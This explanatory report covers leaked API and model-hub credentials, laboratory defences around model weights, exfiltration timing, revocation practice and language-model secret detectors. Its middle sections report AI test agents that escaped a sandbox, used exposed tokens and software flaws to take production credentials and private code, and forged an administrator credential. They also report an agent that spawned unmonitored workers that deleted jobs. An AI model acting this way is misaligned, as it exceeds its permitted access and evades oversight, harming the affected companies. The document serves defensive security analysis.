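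Most of the examples Wiz describes would not have given an intruder any model weights. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, leaked keys for its own monitoring service, some of which could be used to manage the company's organisation on that service. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, leaked a key for its own service in an MCP configuration file. Both companies fixed their leaks promptly.

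### A token for 1,000 private models

The most relevant leak came from a company that did not allow Wiz to name it. A deleted fork contained a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz also found employees' Weights & Biases keys, which exposed the training data of many private models.

Anyone with a token that can read a repository on a model hub can usually copy the model stored there with an ordinary download. In 2023, Lasso used a leaked token to download a private Microsoft model from Hugging Face, showing that some leaked credentials give intruders access to private weights.

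The value of the 1,000 models is unknown. Wiz does not describe them or report downloading any. Developers often save several versions of a model while they train it, or make small changes to a public model for one customer. A thousand repositories may therefore contain only a few models worth stealing, or none that differ much from public ones.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models in their own systems or in rented data centres, which do not accept Hugging Face tokens. A leaked cloud key might give access to the weights if its owner had permission to read the storage that holds them. None of the large scans of GitHub and Hugging Face reports finding such a key, although the researchers mostly avoided checking what the keys they found could open.

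Researchers sometimes still keep model weights on their own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The talk predicts that companies will increasingly stop this. While such copies exist, a credential that opens one researcher's machine could matter more than one that opens a company's main storage.

### Defences around a laboratory's weights

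Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights in its February 2026 risk report. Suppose one of its engineers accidentally publishes a cloud credential that carries permission to read the weights of a leading model. If the controls work as described, a stranger who found the credential would face these obstacles:

1. The storage system rejects requests from outside approved network locations, even if the credential is valid.
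2. Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems that contain weights, and staff log in with a physical security key.
3. Anthropic separates its more sensitive networks from the less sensitive ones, so breaking into an ordinary office system does not automatically lead to the weights.
4. A second employee has to approve each request for access to weights.
5. Staff with privileged cloud access have to log in again every hour.
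6. Limits on outgoing data slow down any large transfer, and other rules stop people from saving weights to storage outside the company's control.

Anthropic also approves the software that can run on employees' devices and monitors its systems centrally for unusual activity.

The rule on network locations is the most relevant to leaked credentials. Anthropic writes that the rule is meant to make stolen tokens useless from an attacker's own infrastructure. The attacker would first have to take over a machine inside an approved network, and someone who can do that may not need a credential from GitHub. On Hugging Face, a token normally works from anywhere, because customers expect to download their models on any computer.

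An API key is even less likely to give access to stored weights. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require a program to read the weights freely, so a company can offer an interface that runs the model without letting anyone copy it. However, the servers that run a popular model have to stay online, so they are harder to isolate than an archive.

Layers of defence protect the weights only if one mistake can't disable several of them. If an administrator's credential let its holder change the network rules, approve their own requests and switch off monitoring, anyone who obtained it could defeat most of the defences at once. Requiring a second person's approval is meant to prevent this, but that depends on no account being able to bypass the requirement.

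### How long it takes to copy a model

The limits on outgoing data work because the weights of leading models are large. RAND estimated in 2024 that they took up terabytes, and Anthropic describes its own as "multi-terabyte". Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes, or 2 × 10¹² bytes. A byte has eight bits, so an intruder has to move 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The time depends on the speed of the connection:

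- at 1 gigabit per second: 1.6 × 10¹³ / 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours
- at 10 megabits per second: 1.6 × 10¹³ / 10⁷ = 1,600,000 seconds, or about 18.5 days

An intruder could finish the faster transfer overnight, but the slower one would give the company more than two weeks to notice. Having to log in every hour adds to the difficulty. At 10 megabits per second, an intruder can move 4.5 gigabytes an hour and would need 445 sessions to copy the whole model, compared with five at the higher speed.

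These speeds are only examples, because Anthropic does not publish its limits. A company that sends answers to millions of customers can't slow all its outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, so it has to set limits for particular machines or parts of the network. An intruder who found a route without a limit could avoid the delay.

The same limit protects small files much less:

| What the intruder copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
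|---|---|---|---|
| A large commercial model | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each | 14 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| A collection of source code or test data | 731 megabytes | 6 seconds | 10 minutes |

Many private models on Hugging Face are probably closer to the second row than the first. For them, a limit on outgoing data would make little difference even if the site had one.

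Protecting source code is a separate problem from protecting weights. A laboratory can lock weights in one place, but hundreds of researchers need to read the code. A thief who took the code would still have to pay for the training. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve models, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

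### What the laboratories promise

RAND's 2024 report gave companies and governments a common scale for these defences. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels. According to *Security*, a system at Level 1 can resist amateurs, and one at Level 3 can resist cybercrime groups or insiders. Level 5 is for a company that is a priority target for state hackers.

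Leaked credentials are a small part of what the levels cover. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. A company would still have to defend against most of them even if it never leaked another key.

Anthropic's stated aim resembles RAND's Level 3, although the company does not use RAND's levels to describe its defences. It wants to protect the weights of its more capable models against most attackers outside governments, including criminals and corporate spies. This aim explicitly excludes state programmes that target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access.

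Anthropic does not claim that it can stop sophisticated insiders, which matters here because a leaked credential can give an outsider some of an insider's permissions. The credential doesn't give the outsider an approved laptop, a physical security key or access to the right network, but if those requirements have exceptions, the outsider may be able to do what an insider could.

The position had not changed much by August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that no leading AI developer, including Anthropic, can reliably protect its weights from the most capable state attackers. It again lists ten controls but redacts caveats on six of them without showing which six, so an outside reader can't tell whether the rule on network locations or the requirement for a second person has known gaps.

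An incident from the same period shows that controls may not cover every route to sensitive resources. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that ran without permission checks or monitoring, and staff discovered them only after one deleted a large number of jobs. The incident did not involve theft of weights, and Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented it.

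Work on the highest security level has only begun. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is the first version of a standard for data centres that could withstand the most capable state attackers. The incentive to steal weights may be growing. The August commentary points out that copying them becomes relatively more attractive as companies check customers more carefully and make distillation harder.

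### The July 2026 intrusion

The best evidence on how fast an intruder can use leaked credentials comes from AI agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and reached the internet. They were looking for solutions to their test and inferred that Hugging Face might have those solutions.

OpenAI published a technical report with the times at which the agents obtained credentials. All times are UTC:

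- 10 July, 09:41. An agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had write access and shared the tokens with other agents.
- 11 July, 05:04. Agents shared credentials for Hugging Face's own production systems, the ones that run the live site.
- 12 July, 16:18. Agents collected more production credentials, including database logins, tokens for the company's internal messaging and dozens of keys for outside services.
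- 13 July, 00:50. Agents copied private source code. By the end they had downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents took about 19 hours from finding the user tokens to get production credentials, and about 63 hours to get the source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's service credentials. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it published the disclosure.

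Agents had used exposed tokens at least twice before the July intrusion. On 13 May, during an earlier training run, an agent used an exposed Hugging Face token to look for a missing file. On 26 May, agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May events were connected to the intrusion.

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. It found the intrusion itself and revoked the affected credentials before it knew their source. A week later, OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and that OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident.

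An intruder who finds a live credential will often have time to use it. Hugging Face responded within days, which is fast for an intrusion with valid credentials, but the agents had already taken what they were looking for. Other owners are slower. The leaked xAI key worked for almost two months, and almost half of Wiz's warnings to AI companies did not arrive or received no reply.

Whether an intruder has time to copy a model depends on its size and on the limits described above. The agents' last recorded action came about 57 hours after they first shared production credentials. In that time, an intruder could have copied a 2-terabyte model more than twelve times at 1 gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, the intruder would have copied 257 gigabytes, or 13% of the model. An incomplete set of weights may not be very useful.

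There is no report that the agents copied anyone's private models. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the test. The agents were looking for answers, so the fact that no theft of models was reported doesn't show that Hugging Face's defences would have stopped a thief who wanted them. Dubach notes that those defences blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and encryption keys, but that the agents still read one record containing 136 keys.

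### Did the agents need the exposed tokens?

Published accounts of the July intrusion differ on how important the leaked tokens were. The intrusion would be a strong warning about such tokens if the agents could not have got in without them. OpenAI writes that the agents used exposed user credentials "together with vulnerabilities" in Hugging Face's systems to gain more access. Cybersecurity Dive likewise reports that an agent used the credentials to combine several software flaws. Hugging Face's first disclosure describes the data-processing system as the way in and does not mention exposed user tokens.

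These versions of events are compatible. The tokens let the agents upload files to Hugging Face under other people's accounts, and flaws in the software that processed those files then exposed the production credentials. The tokens alone would not have been enough, because a user token would not normally give access to the company's own systems.

The agents probably didn't need the tokens, because anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload a dataset. Opening one takes an AI agent some effort, but agents have done similar things. In a UK AI Security Institute test later in July, an Anthropic model registered accounts on a real website, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The exposed tokens saved OpenAI's agents that step and made their uploads look as if they came from established users.

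If Hugging Face had revoked all 14 tokens on 9 July, it might have delayed the intrusion, but the flaws would have remained. Fixing only the flaws would have stopped the agents from reaching the company's production systems by the same route, but they could still have used the tokens to read and change whatever the 14 users could.

The production credentials were far more important, because the agents used them to move between systems and reach the source code. GitGuardian argues that reusable credentials did the real damage, which is true of those the agents took from inside Hugging Face. But its account draws the same lesson from leaked and stolen credentials. Scanning public repositories would have found the 14 user tokens, but not the production credentials, because nobody had published them.

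GitGuardian, citing an update from OpenAI, reports that the agents also found exposed logins for four accounts on four public services. They used one account to relay traffic and store files and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

### Inside OpenAI's own systems

The same agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, along with credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 19 July, the agents read 956 entries from the service where the company stores its credentials, according to OpenAI's timeline.

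In a separate test run that day, another internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind. A signing key lets its holder create credentials that a system will accept. The agents used it to make themselves an administrator credential. Revoking individual tokens does little in such a case unless the company also replaces the signing key.

OpenAI does not describe any copying of weights, and its agents were not trying to copy them. It also does not explain which defences separated the systems the agents reached from where it keeps its models, so the incident doesn't show that the agents could have taken the weights. However, several layers of a leading laboratory's security failed within a short time, which makes it harder to assume that the remaining layers would hold.

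OpenAI is now restricting outgoing connections from its research systems to approved destinations and placing high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation. Compromised programs should no longer be able to change their own network limits. The company also moved the weights of the research model behind most of the intrusion to restricted storage and removed copies from their original research locations. This was meant to keep the model from running again, but it also leaves fewer places from which the weights could be stolen.

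The argument that a leaked credential can lead to stolen weights is weakest for a laboratory's strongest models. There is no public case of anyone copying such a model with a credential found on GitHub or Hugging Face, and a thief would probably need other flaws as well, as OpenAI's agents did. But one token with read access can be enough to copy private models on a hub.

### Changing a model with a write token

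An intruder can do harm by changing a model, without copying terabytes or keeping a secret copy. If Ana's leaked token has the write role, a stranger can replace the weights in her repository, edit the description or add files. Anyone who then downloads her model gets the altered version and may trust it because it comes from her account.

The harm from tampering with a model depends on how many people use it. Changing a private model that only one person downloads puts only that person's work at risk. With the tokens Lasso found in 2023, an intruder could have changed models that people had downloaded millions of times. An intruder gains nothing by stealing a copy of a public model, since anyone can download it, but permission to change it could be very valuable.

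Changing a model also leaves more evidence than copying it. A download changes nothing in the repository, but an ordinary upload to Hugging Face creates a commit, so Ana can see the change, compare the versions and restore the old one. Restoring it does not repair copies of the altered model that other people have already downloaded. Users can reduce the risk of getting one by requesting a particular commit instead of the latest version.

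A write token for Hugging Face would not normally let an intruder change a commercial model such as Claude or GPT, because the developer runs it from weights stored elsewhere. The intruder would need permission to change those files or the system that loads them, and would face many of the same defences as someone trying to steal the weights. Limits on outgoing data would help less, because the intruder would be sending data in.

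OpenAI's agents had write access to 14 users' accounts, and later obtained credentials that could change some of Hugging Face's internal systems. They created repositories and uploaded datasets, some of which they used to store data or pass instructions. On 13 July they changed a private source code repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change. The proposal was closed, and the change never became part of Hugging Face's software.

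In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that it had verified its published packages and container images as clean. The claim about packages and images is stronger because it reports the result of a check, while the other means only that the company had found nothing so far. The later timeline quoted by Schneier goes further, stating that the intrusion affected no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages apart from the five datasets.

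These findings concern content that belonged to Hugging Face's customers, so they don't rule out that the agents wrote to the public site. OpenAI reports that one agent "repurposed" a public dataset repository to store private data it had taken, but does not say whose repository it was. If the agents had created it themselves, the two accounts agree. If it belonged to one of the 14 users, the agents changed a customer's public repository, though perhaps not one that anybody else relied on.

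## Detecting, revoking and replacing exposed credentials

A leaked credential is dangerous only while the service that issued it still accepts it. Suppose Ana is about to publish her translation key for a second time. Four things could limit the damage:

- GitHub blocks the push, so the key never becomes public.
- A scanner notices the key after she has published it.
- Someone tells her about it.
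- She or the translation service revokes the key.

Blocking works only before the key leaks. Detecting the key and telling Ana don't stop it from working, so they help only if someone then revokes it. Only revocation disables the copies in old commits, datasets and other people's files.

### A race between intruder and owner

A leaked key does harm only if an intruder finds it before someone revokes it. Suppose intruders come across such keys at random and take M days on average. If the key works for T days after the leak, the chance that an intruder finds it in time is

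P = 1 − e^(−T/M)

If M is one day and Ana revokes the key after three days, the chance is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. If she revokes it after five minutes, T is 5/1,440 of a day and the chance is about 0.35%.

| Average time to find the key | Revoked after 5 minutes | Revoked after 3 days | Revoked after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 day | 0.35% | 95% | Almost 100% |
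| 1 year | 0.001% | 0.8% | 98% |

These averages are invented, and real searches are less steady. New files on GitHub can appear in search results within seconds, so the first minutes may be the most dangerous. A key that spreads through datasets may become easier to find over time. The model also counts every discovery as harmful, although many live keys give access to nothing valuable. Even so, the last column shows that slow revocation is dangerous, because an intruder will probably find even an obscure key within four years.

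### How long leaked credentials keep working

GitGuardian has retested a set of leaked credentials that it confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026.

GitGuardian also describes this as 64% of all the secrets leaked in 2022. That description is too broad because the set leaves out credentials that the company could not test and those that owners revoked quickly, before the first test.

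Only about 9% of the credentials that still worked in January 2025 had stopped working a year later (1 − 64/70). At that rate, half of the remainder would take more than seven years to stop working. Earlier losses were somewhat faster, at roughly 11% to 16% a year, which suggests that owners who act tend to do so early.

In one of the longest known exposures, someone published a credential for a Toyota data server on GitHub in 2017, and Toyota took more than five years to revoke it, according to *Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2023). The credential gave access to the connected-car accounts of 296,019 customers.

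### Why owners delay

Revoking a credential is easy if nothing depends on it. But a company may have copied it into build systems, several repositories and container images, and shared it with other teams. If the company revokes it before updating every copy, the programs that still use it stop working. GitGuardian says many teams choose to "do nothing" because they are afraid of breaking something.

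Some owners take an exposed server offline without revoking the credentials on it. In 2025, GitGuardian found thousands of company servers that were open to the public by mistake. About 18% of those storing packaged software went offline within weeks, but some of the credentials found on them still worked.

Krause and colleagues surveyed 109 developers in 2021 and interviewed 14 who had experienced a leak. In the survey, 54% named revoking or replacing the credential as a remedy, though some were answering hypothetically. Of the 14 interviewed, ten had revoked or replaced the credential and three had done neither.

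Five of the developers interviewed found the clean-up cumbersome, and three struggled to judge what the leak could lead to. Several misunderstood how Git works, so they may have thought that deleting a key removed it. GitHub had alerted seven of the developers, but three discovered their leak only weeks after the notification.

Fear of punishment may add to the delay. One survey respondent described a team leader who dismissed the whole team after a leak. Krause and colleagues warn that such reactions could discourage people from reporting future leaks.

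### Blocking a push to GitHub

Push protection blocks recognised credentials in command-line pushes, website edits and uploads, and requests from other programs, according to GitHub's *About push protection*. For public repositories, it also covers changes made through GitHub's MCP server, which lets AI agents work with the site.

GitHub's push protection has two versions. One covers a user's pushes to any public repository and is on by default. The other covers all pushes to a particular repository, whoever makes them, and is normally off. However, *Secret scanning and push protection are enabled by default* (GitHub, 2024) explains that since March 2024 GitHub has turned on the repository version for new public repositories in personal accounts. That change did not apply to existing repositories or to those of organisations.

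A developer can override the block by choosing one of three reasons. If the repository has its own protection, GitHub records the override and notifies administrators who are watching the repository:

| Reason the developer gives | What GitHub does |
|---|---|
| "It's used in tests" | Creates an alert and closes it |
| "It's a false positive" | Creates an alert and closes it |
| "I'll fix it later" | Creates an alert and leaves it open |

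If a developer mistakes a real key for a false alarm, no alert stays open to remind anyone about it. If only the user's own protection is on, overriding it creates no alert at all.

Push protection also misses many types of credential. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* listed 532 patterns in November 2026, but push protection blocks only the newest token formats that GitHub can recognise with confidence, so an older token that still works may get through. In May 2026, GitHub could use AI to find ordinary passwords in a repository, but it did not block pushes that contained them.

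Push protection also has gaps for new services. GitHub began blocking keys for the AI company Mistral by default only in August 2026, according to its *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Truffle Security found that push protection does not cover 51.8% of live credentials by default. Adding one more key type would probably change that figure little.

### Email and automatic revocation on Hugging Face

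Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* describes how the platform runs TruffleHog on every push and emails the user if it finds a working credential. The scan does not block the push, so a key in a public file is already exposed by the time the email arrives.

Users can turn these emails off. Hugging Face sends no email if it cannot confirm that the credential works, even if only a network error prevented the check. It warns that an unconfirmed credential may still be dangerous.

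For copied credentials, the email goes to the publisher of the dataset, who cannot revoke them.

Hugging Face goes further for organisations on its Enterprise plan, immediately revoking any of their Hugging Face tokens that appear in a public repository or storage bucket. Ayrey explains that this did not protect the live Hugging Face tokens in Truffle Security's scan because some belonged to users without an Enterprise plan and others were in text copied from elsewhere.

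An Enterprise administrator can also revoke a member's token, but only for the organisation's own resources. According to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, the token still works everywhere else. If a leaked token also opens the member's personal account, that account remains exposed.

### What the issuing service does

GitHub runs a partner programme for credentials that other companies issue. When it finds a partner's credential in a public repository, it forwards the credential to the partner, which decides what to do next.

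Companies respond differently to exposed credentials. The cloud provider Volcengine said it would email the customer and leave the credential unchanged, according to GitHub (2024). HubSpot, which makes marketing software, also tells the customer, but HubSpot's *Public Beta* (2024) announced that the company had begun automatically cancelling its tokens when they appeared on GitHub, which makes the exposed copies useless.

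Anthropic is also a partner. GitHub forwards exposed Anthropic API keys to the company, blocks pushes that contain them, and can test whether they work. GitHub does not say what Anthropic does with the keys.

Truffle Security's scan of Hugging Face datasets found live keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI and Anthropic, so none of the three companies had cancelled every publicly leaked key. Only 26 of the keys were Anthropic's, which could mean that it cancels leaked keys faster or that fewer of its keys had leaked. The scan does not show how quickly any of the companies acts after learning of a leak.

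### Reporting thousands of keys at once

GitGuardian sent 2.5 million alert emails to developers in 2025, or about one for every 11 credentials it detected. The owner may not revoke the credential even after receiving an email, as Demir and colleagues found when they warned website owners.

Truffle Security relied mainly on the issuing services to deal with the 221,303 credentials it found. It delayed publication until the people with the most critical leaks confirmed receiving its warning. Ayrey argues that a list of leaked keys is "just a spreadsheet nobody can act on" if issuers offer no way to revoke keys in bulk.

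GitHub and Hugging Face now let anyone who finds one of their tokens revoke it without logging in. GitHub (2026) accepts up to 1,000 tokens per request and 60 requests an hour, so a single request could hold all 349 live GitHub tokens in Truffle Security's scan. Hugging Face also accepts batches. It gives the same reply whether or not a token exists, so an intruder can't use the service to find out which tokens work.

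Both companies email the owner, who has to create a new token. The drawback is that a stranger can stop Ana's program without warning, but that stranger already has her token and could do something worse with it. For a token that has been public for months, an interruption is usually a smaller risk than misuse.

### Can language models find more credentials?

Language models can read the code around a string, which should help them tell a real key from a placeholder. Three studies from 2025 report high scores, but their tests differ in important ways.

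*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 818 repositories as Basak and colleagues. The researchers used search patterns to find possible credentials, then gave each one to a language model with about 200 characters of surrounding code. They tested the models on 3,000 strings, half of them real credentials.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Argus*, built a system that starts with TruffleHog's results and examines each string in up to three stages:

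1. It checks the string itself for placeholders and formatting errors.
2. It reads the surrounding text for signs that the string is only an example.
3. It looks for other files in the project that use the credential. A private key that payment code loads, for instance, is probably real.

In the third study, *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, Biringa and Kul (2025) used GPT-2, an early language model, to turn credentials into lists of numbers. A second program then classified those lists. The data came from CredData, a public collection with 4,583 labelled credentials.

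| Source | Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o, given a few examples | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Argus | 96.4% | 94.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o alone | 72.2% | 92.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gitleaks (pattern matching) | 78.8% | 46.4% |
| Biringa and Kul | GPT-2 with a classifier | 99.8% | 97.5% |
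| Biringa and Kul | Gitleaks (pattern matching) | 52.5% | 24.4% |

A tool's recall depends heavily on which credentials the test contains, so scores from different tests are not comparable. Gitleaks found 88% of the credentials in the test by Basak and colleagues, but 46% and 24% in these two tests.

Rahman and colleagues' trained model missed 37 of the 1,500 real credentials and raised only 4 false alarms. However, it classified only strings that a search pattern had already found, so the 37 misses exclude any credentials that the patterns didn't find. Most of the real credentials in the data are also repeats, and the researchers split the data at random, so some of the test credentials may also have been in the training data.

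Half of the strings in that test were real, but real credentials are much rarer in ordinary scans. Wang and colleagues checked 2,000 of TruffleHog's reports by hand and judged fewer than 3.4% to be genuine leaks. A model that correctly classifies 95% of real credentials and 95% of harmless strings would have 95% precision in a test with equal numbers of each. Among 1,000 reports with 34 real credentials, it would find about 32 but also raise 48 false alarms, so its precision would be only 40%. The trained Llama model's precision would be about 93% if its error rates stayed the same.

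Argus was tested on a much smaller set of 97 hand-picked cases. Its percentages imply that it found 53 credentials, missed three and raised two false alarms. The third stage seems to matter most, since precision was only 83.3% with the first two. The whole test cost $2.21, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using such a system.

Biringa and Kul's comparison is the least convincing. They describe a classifier that sorts strings into eight types of credential, with no category for harmless strings. Its scores may therefore measure how well it identifies the type of a known credential, which is easier than finding one. They also took Gitleaks' scores from an earlier benchmark instead of running Gitleaks on the same test.

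Better analysis cannot find credentials in content that a scanner doesn't examine. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, TruffleHog reached 89.9% precision on live web applications but found only 36.6% of the credentials. SecretSifter, which examines an application while it runs, found 77.8% with similar precision.

The first two studies provide good evidence that language models can remove many of the false alarms from pattern matching, but weaker evidence that the models find credentials no pattern would catch.

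### Can an assistant stop a leak?

An assistant could use the same ability before it commits code. With GitGuardian's add-on for OpenClaw, the agent runs GitGuardian's scanner when a user asks, "Is this safe to push?" The check depends on the user remembering to ask, and GitGuardian reports no test of how many leaks the add-on prevents.

Rahman and colleagues' model should be fast enough, since it needed about 0.19 seconds per string on one graphics card. It runs on a developer's own hardware, so developers don't have to send a suspected key to an outside company to find out whether it is real.

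The evidence shows that AI can detect leaks, but none of these studies measures how often a coding assistant in normal use refuses to commit a working key or warns the developer first. Researchers could test this by placing fake but realistic keys in projects, asking agents to commit the work, and counting how many keys reach the repository.

### Credentials that do less harm when they leak

Owners can also make a leak less serious in advance. The most thorough method is not to store a long-lasting credential at all. Suppose Ana has an automatic workflow on GitHub that publishes each new version of her translation model to Hugging Face. Since June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), she has not needed to give the workflow a stored token. It works like this:

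1. Ana tells Hugging Face which workflow may publish to her repository.
2. When the workflow starts, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity.
3. Hugging Face checks the statement and issues a token that works for a short time and only for that repository.
4. The workflow publishes the model, and the token soon expires.

If the workflow accidentally prints the token in a public log, an intruder has little time to use it before it expires. If the token lasts one hour and an intruder takes a day on average to find it, the model above gives a 4% chance that the intruder finds it in time, even if Ana never notices the leak. An intruder who controls the workflow itself could still obtain a new token on each run. The method works only with services that support it, so Ana may still need an ordinary key for her translation service.

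Narrow permissions limit what an intruder can do with a leaked token that still works. Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each app or machine. This also lets a user revoke one token without stopping their other programs, though it leaves them with more tokens to manage. Organisations on paid plans can require members to use narrow tokens and require an administrator to approve each one.

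A spending cap limits how much a stolen AI key can cost its owner. Even with a cap of $100 a month, a key that is misused unnoticed for four years could cost $4,800. The cap also does not protect data, and if an intruder uses up the allowance, the owner's program stops working.

Restricting a key to certain network addresses makes a leaked copy useless to most strangers. The restriction suits a company server with a fixed address better than a laptop that moves between networks. If an app shares its address with other customers of a hosting company, some of them may still be able to use the leaked key.

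### Will small developers use them?

The main objection to these methods is that small developers will not bother with them. In the survey by Krause and colleagues, 55% of respondents mentioned keeping credentials outside their code, but only 5.5% mentioned short-lived credentials or regular rotation. Almost everyone interviewed complained about the time and cost of credential management tools. One developer rejected a password vault because it would impose "too many constraints".

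The survey dates from 2021, before some of the easier options existed, but the objection is still strong against any tool that developers have to choose, install and maintain. It is weaker against defaults. GitHub scans every public repository without any setup by the owner, and a service could issue keys that expire or have a narrow scope by default. Some programs would stop working when their keys expired, so the service would have to warn customers and make renewal easy.

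Several of the strongest protections are available only to paying customers. Hugging Face automatically revokes leaked tokens only for Enterprise organisations, and in May 2026 only customers on GitHub's Team and Enterprise plans could have it check whether a leaked credential still worked. A hobbyist like Ana may get a warning, but she usually has to work out what the key gives access to and revoke it herself.
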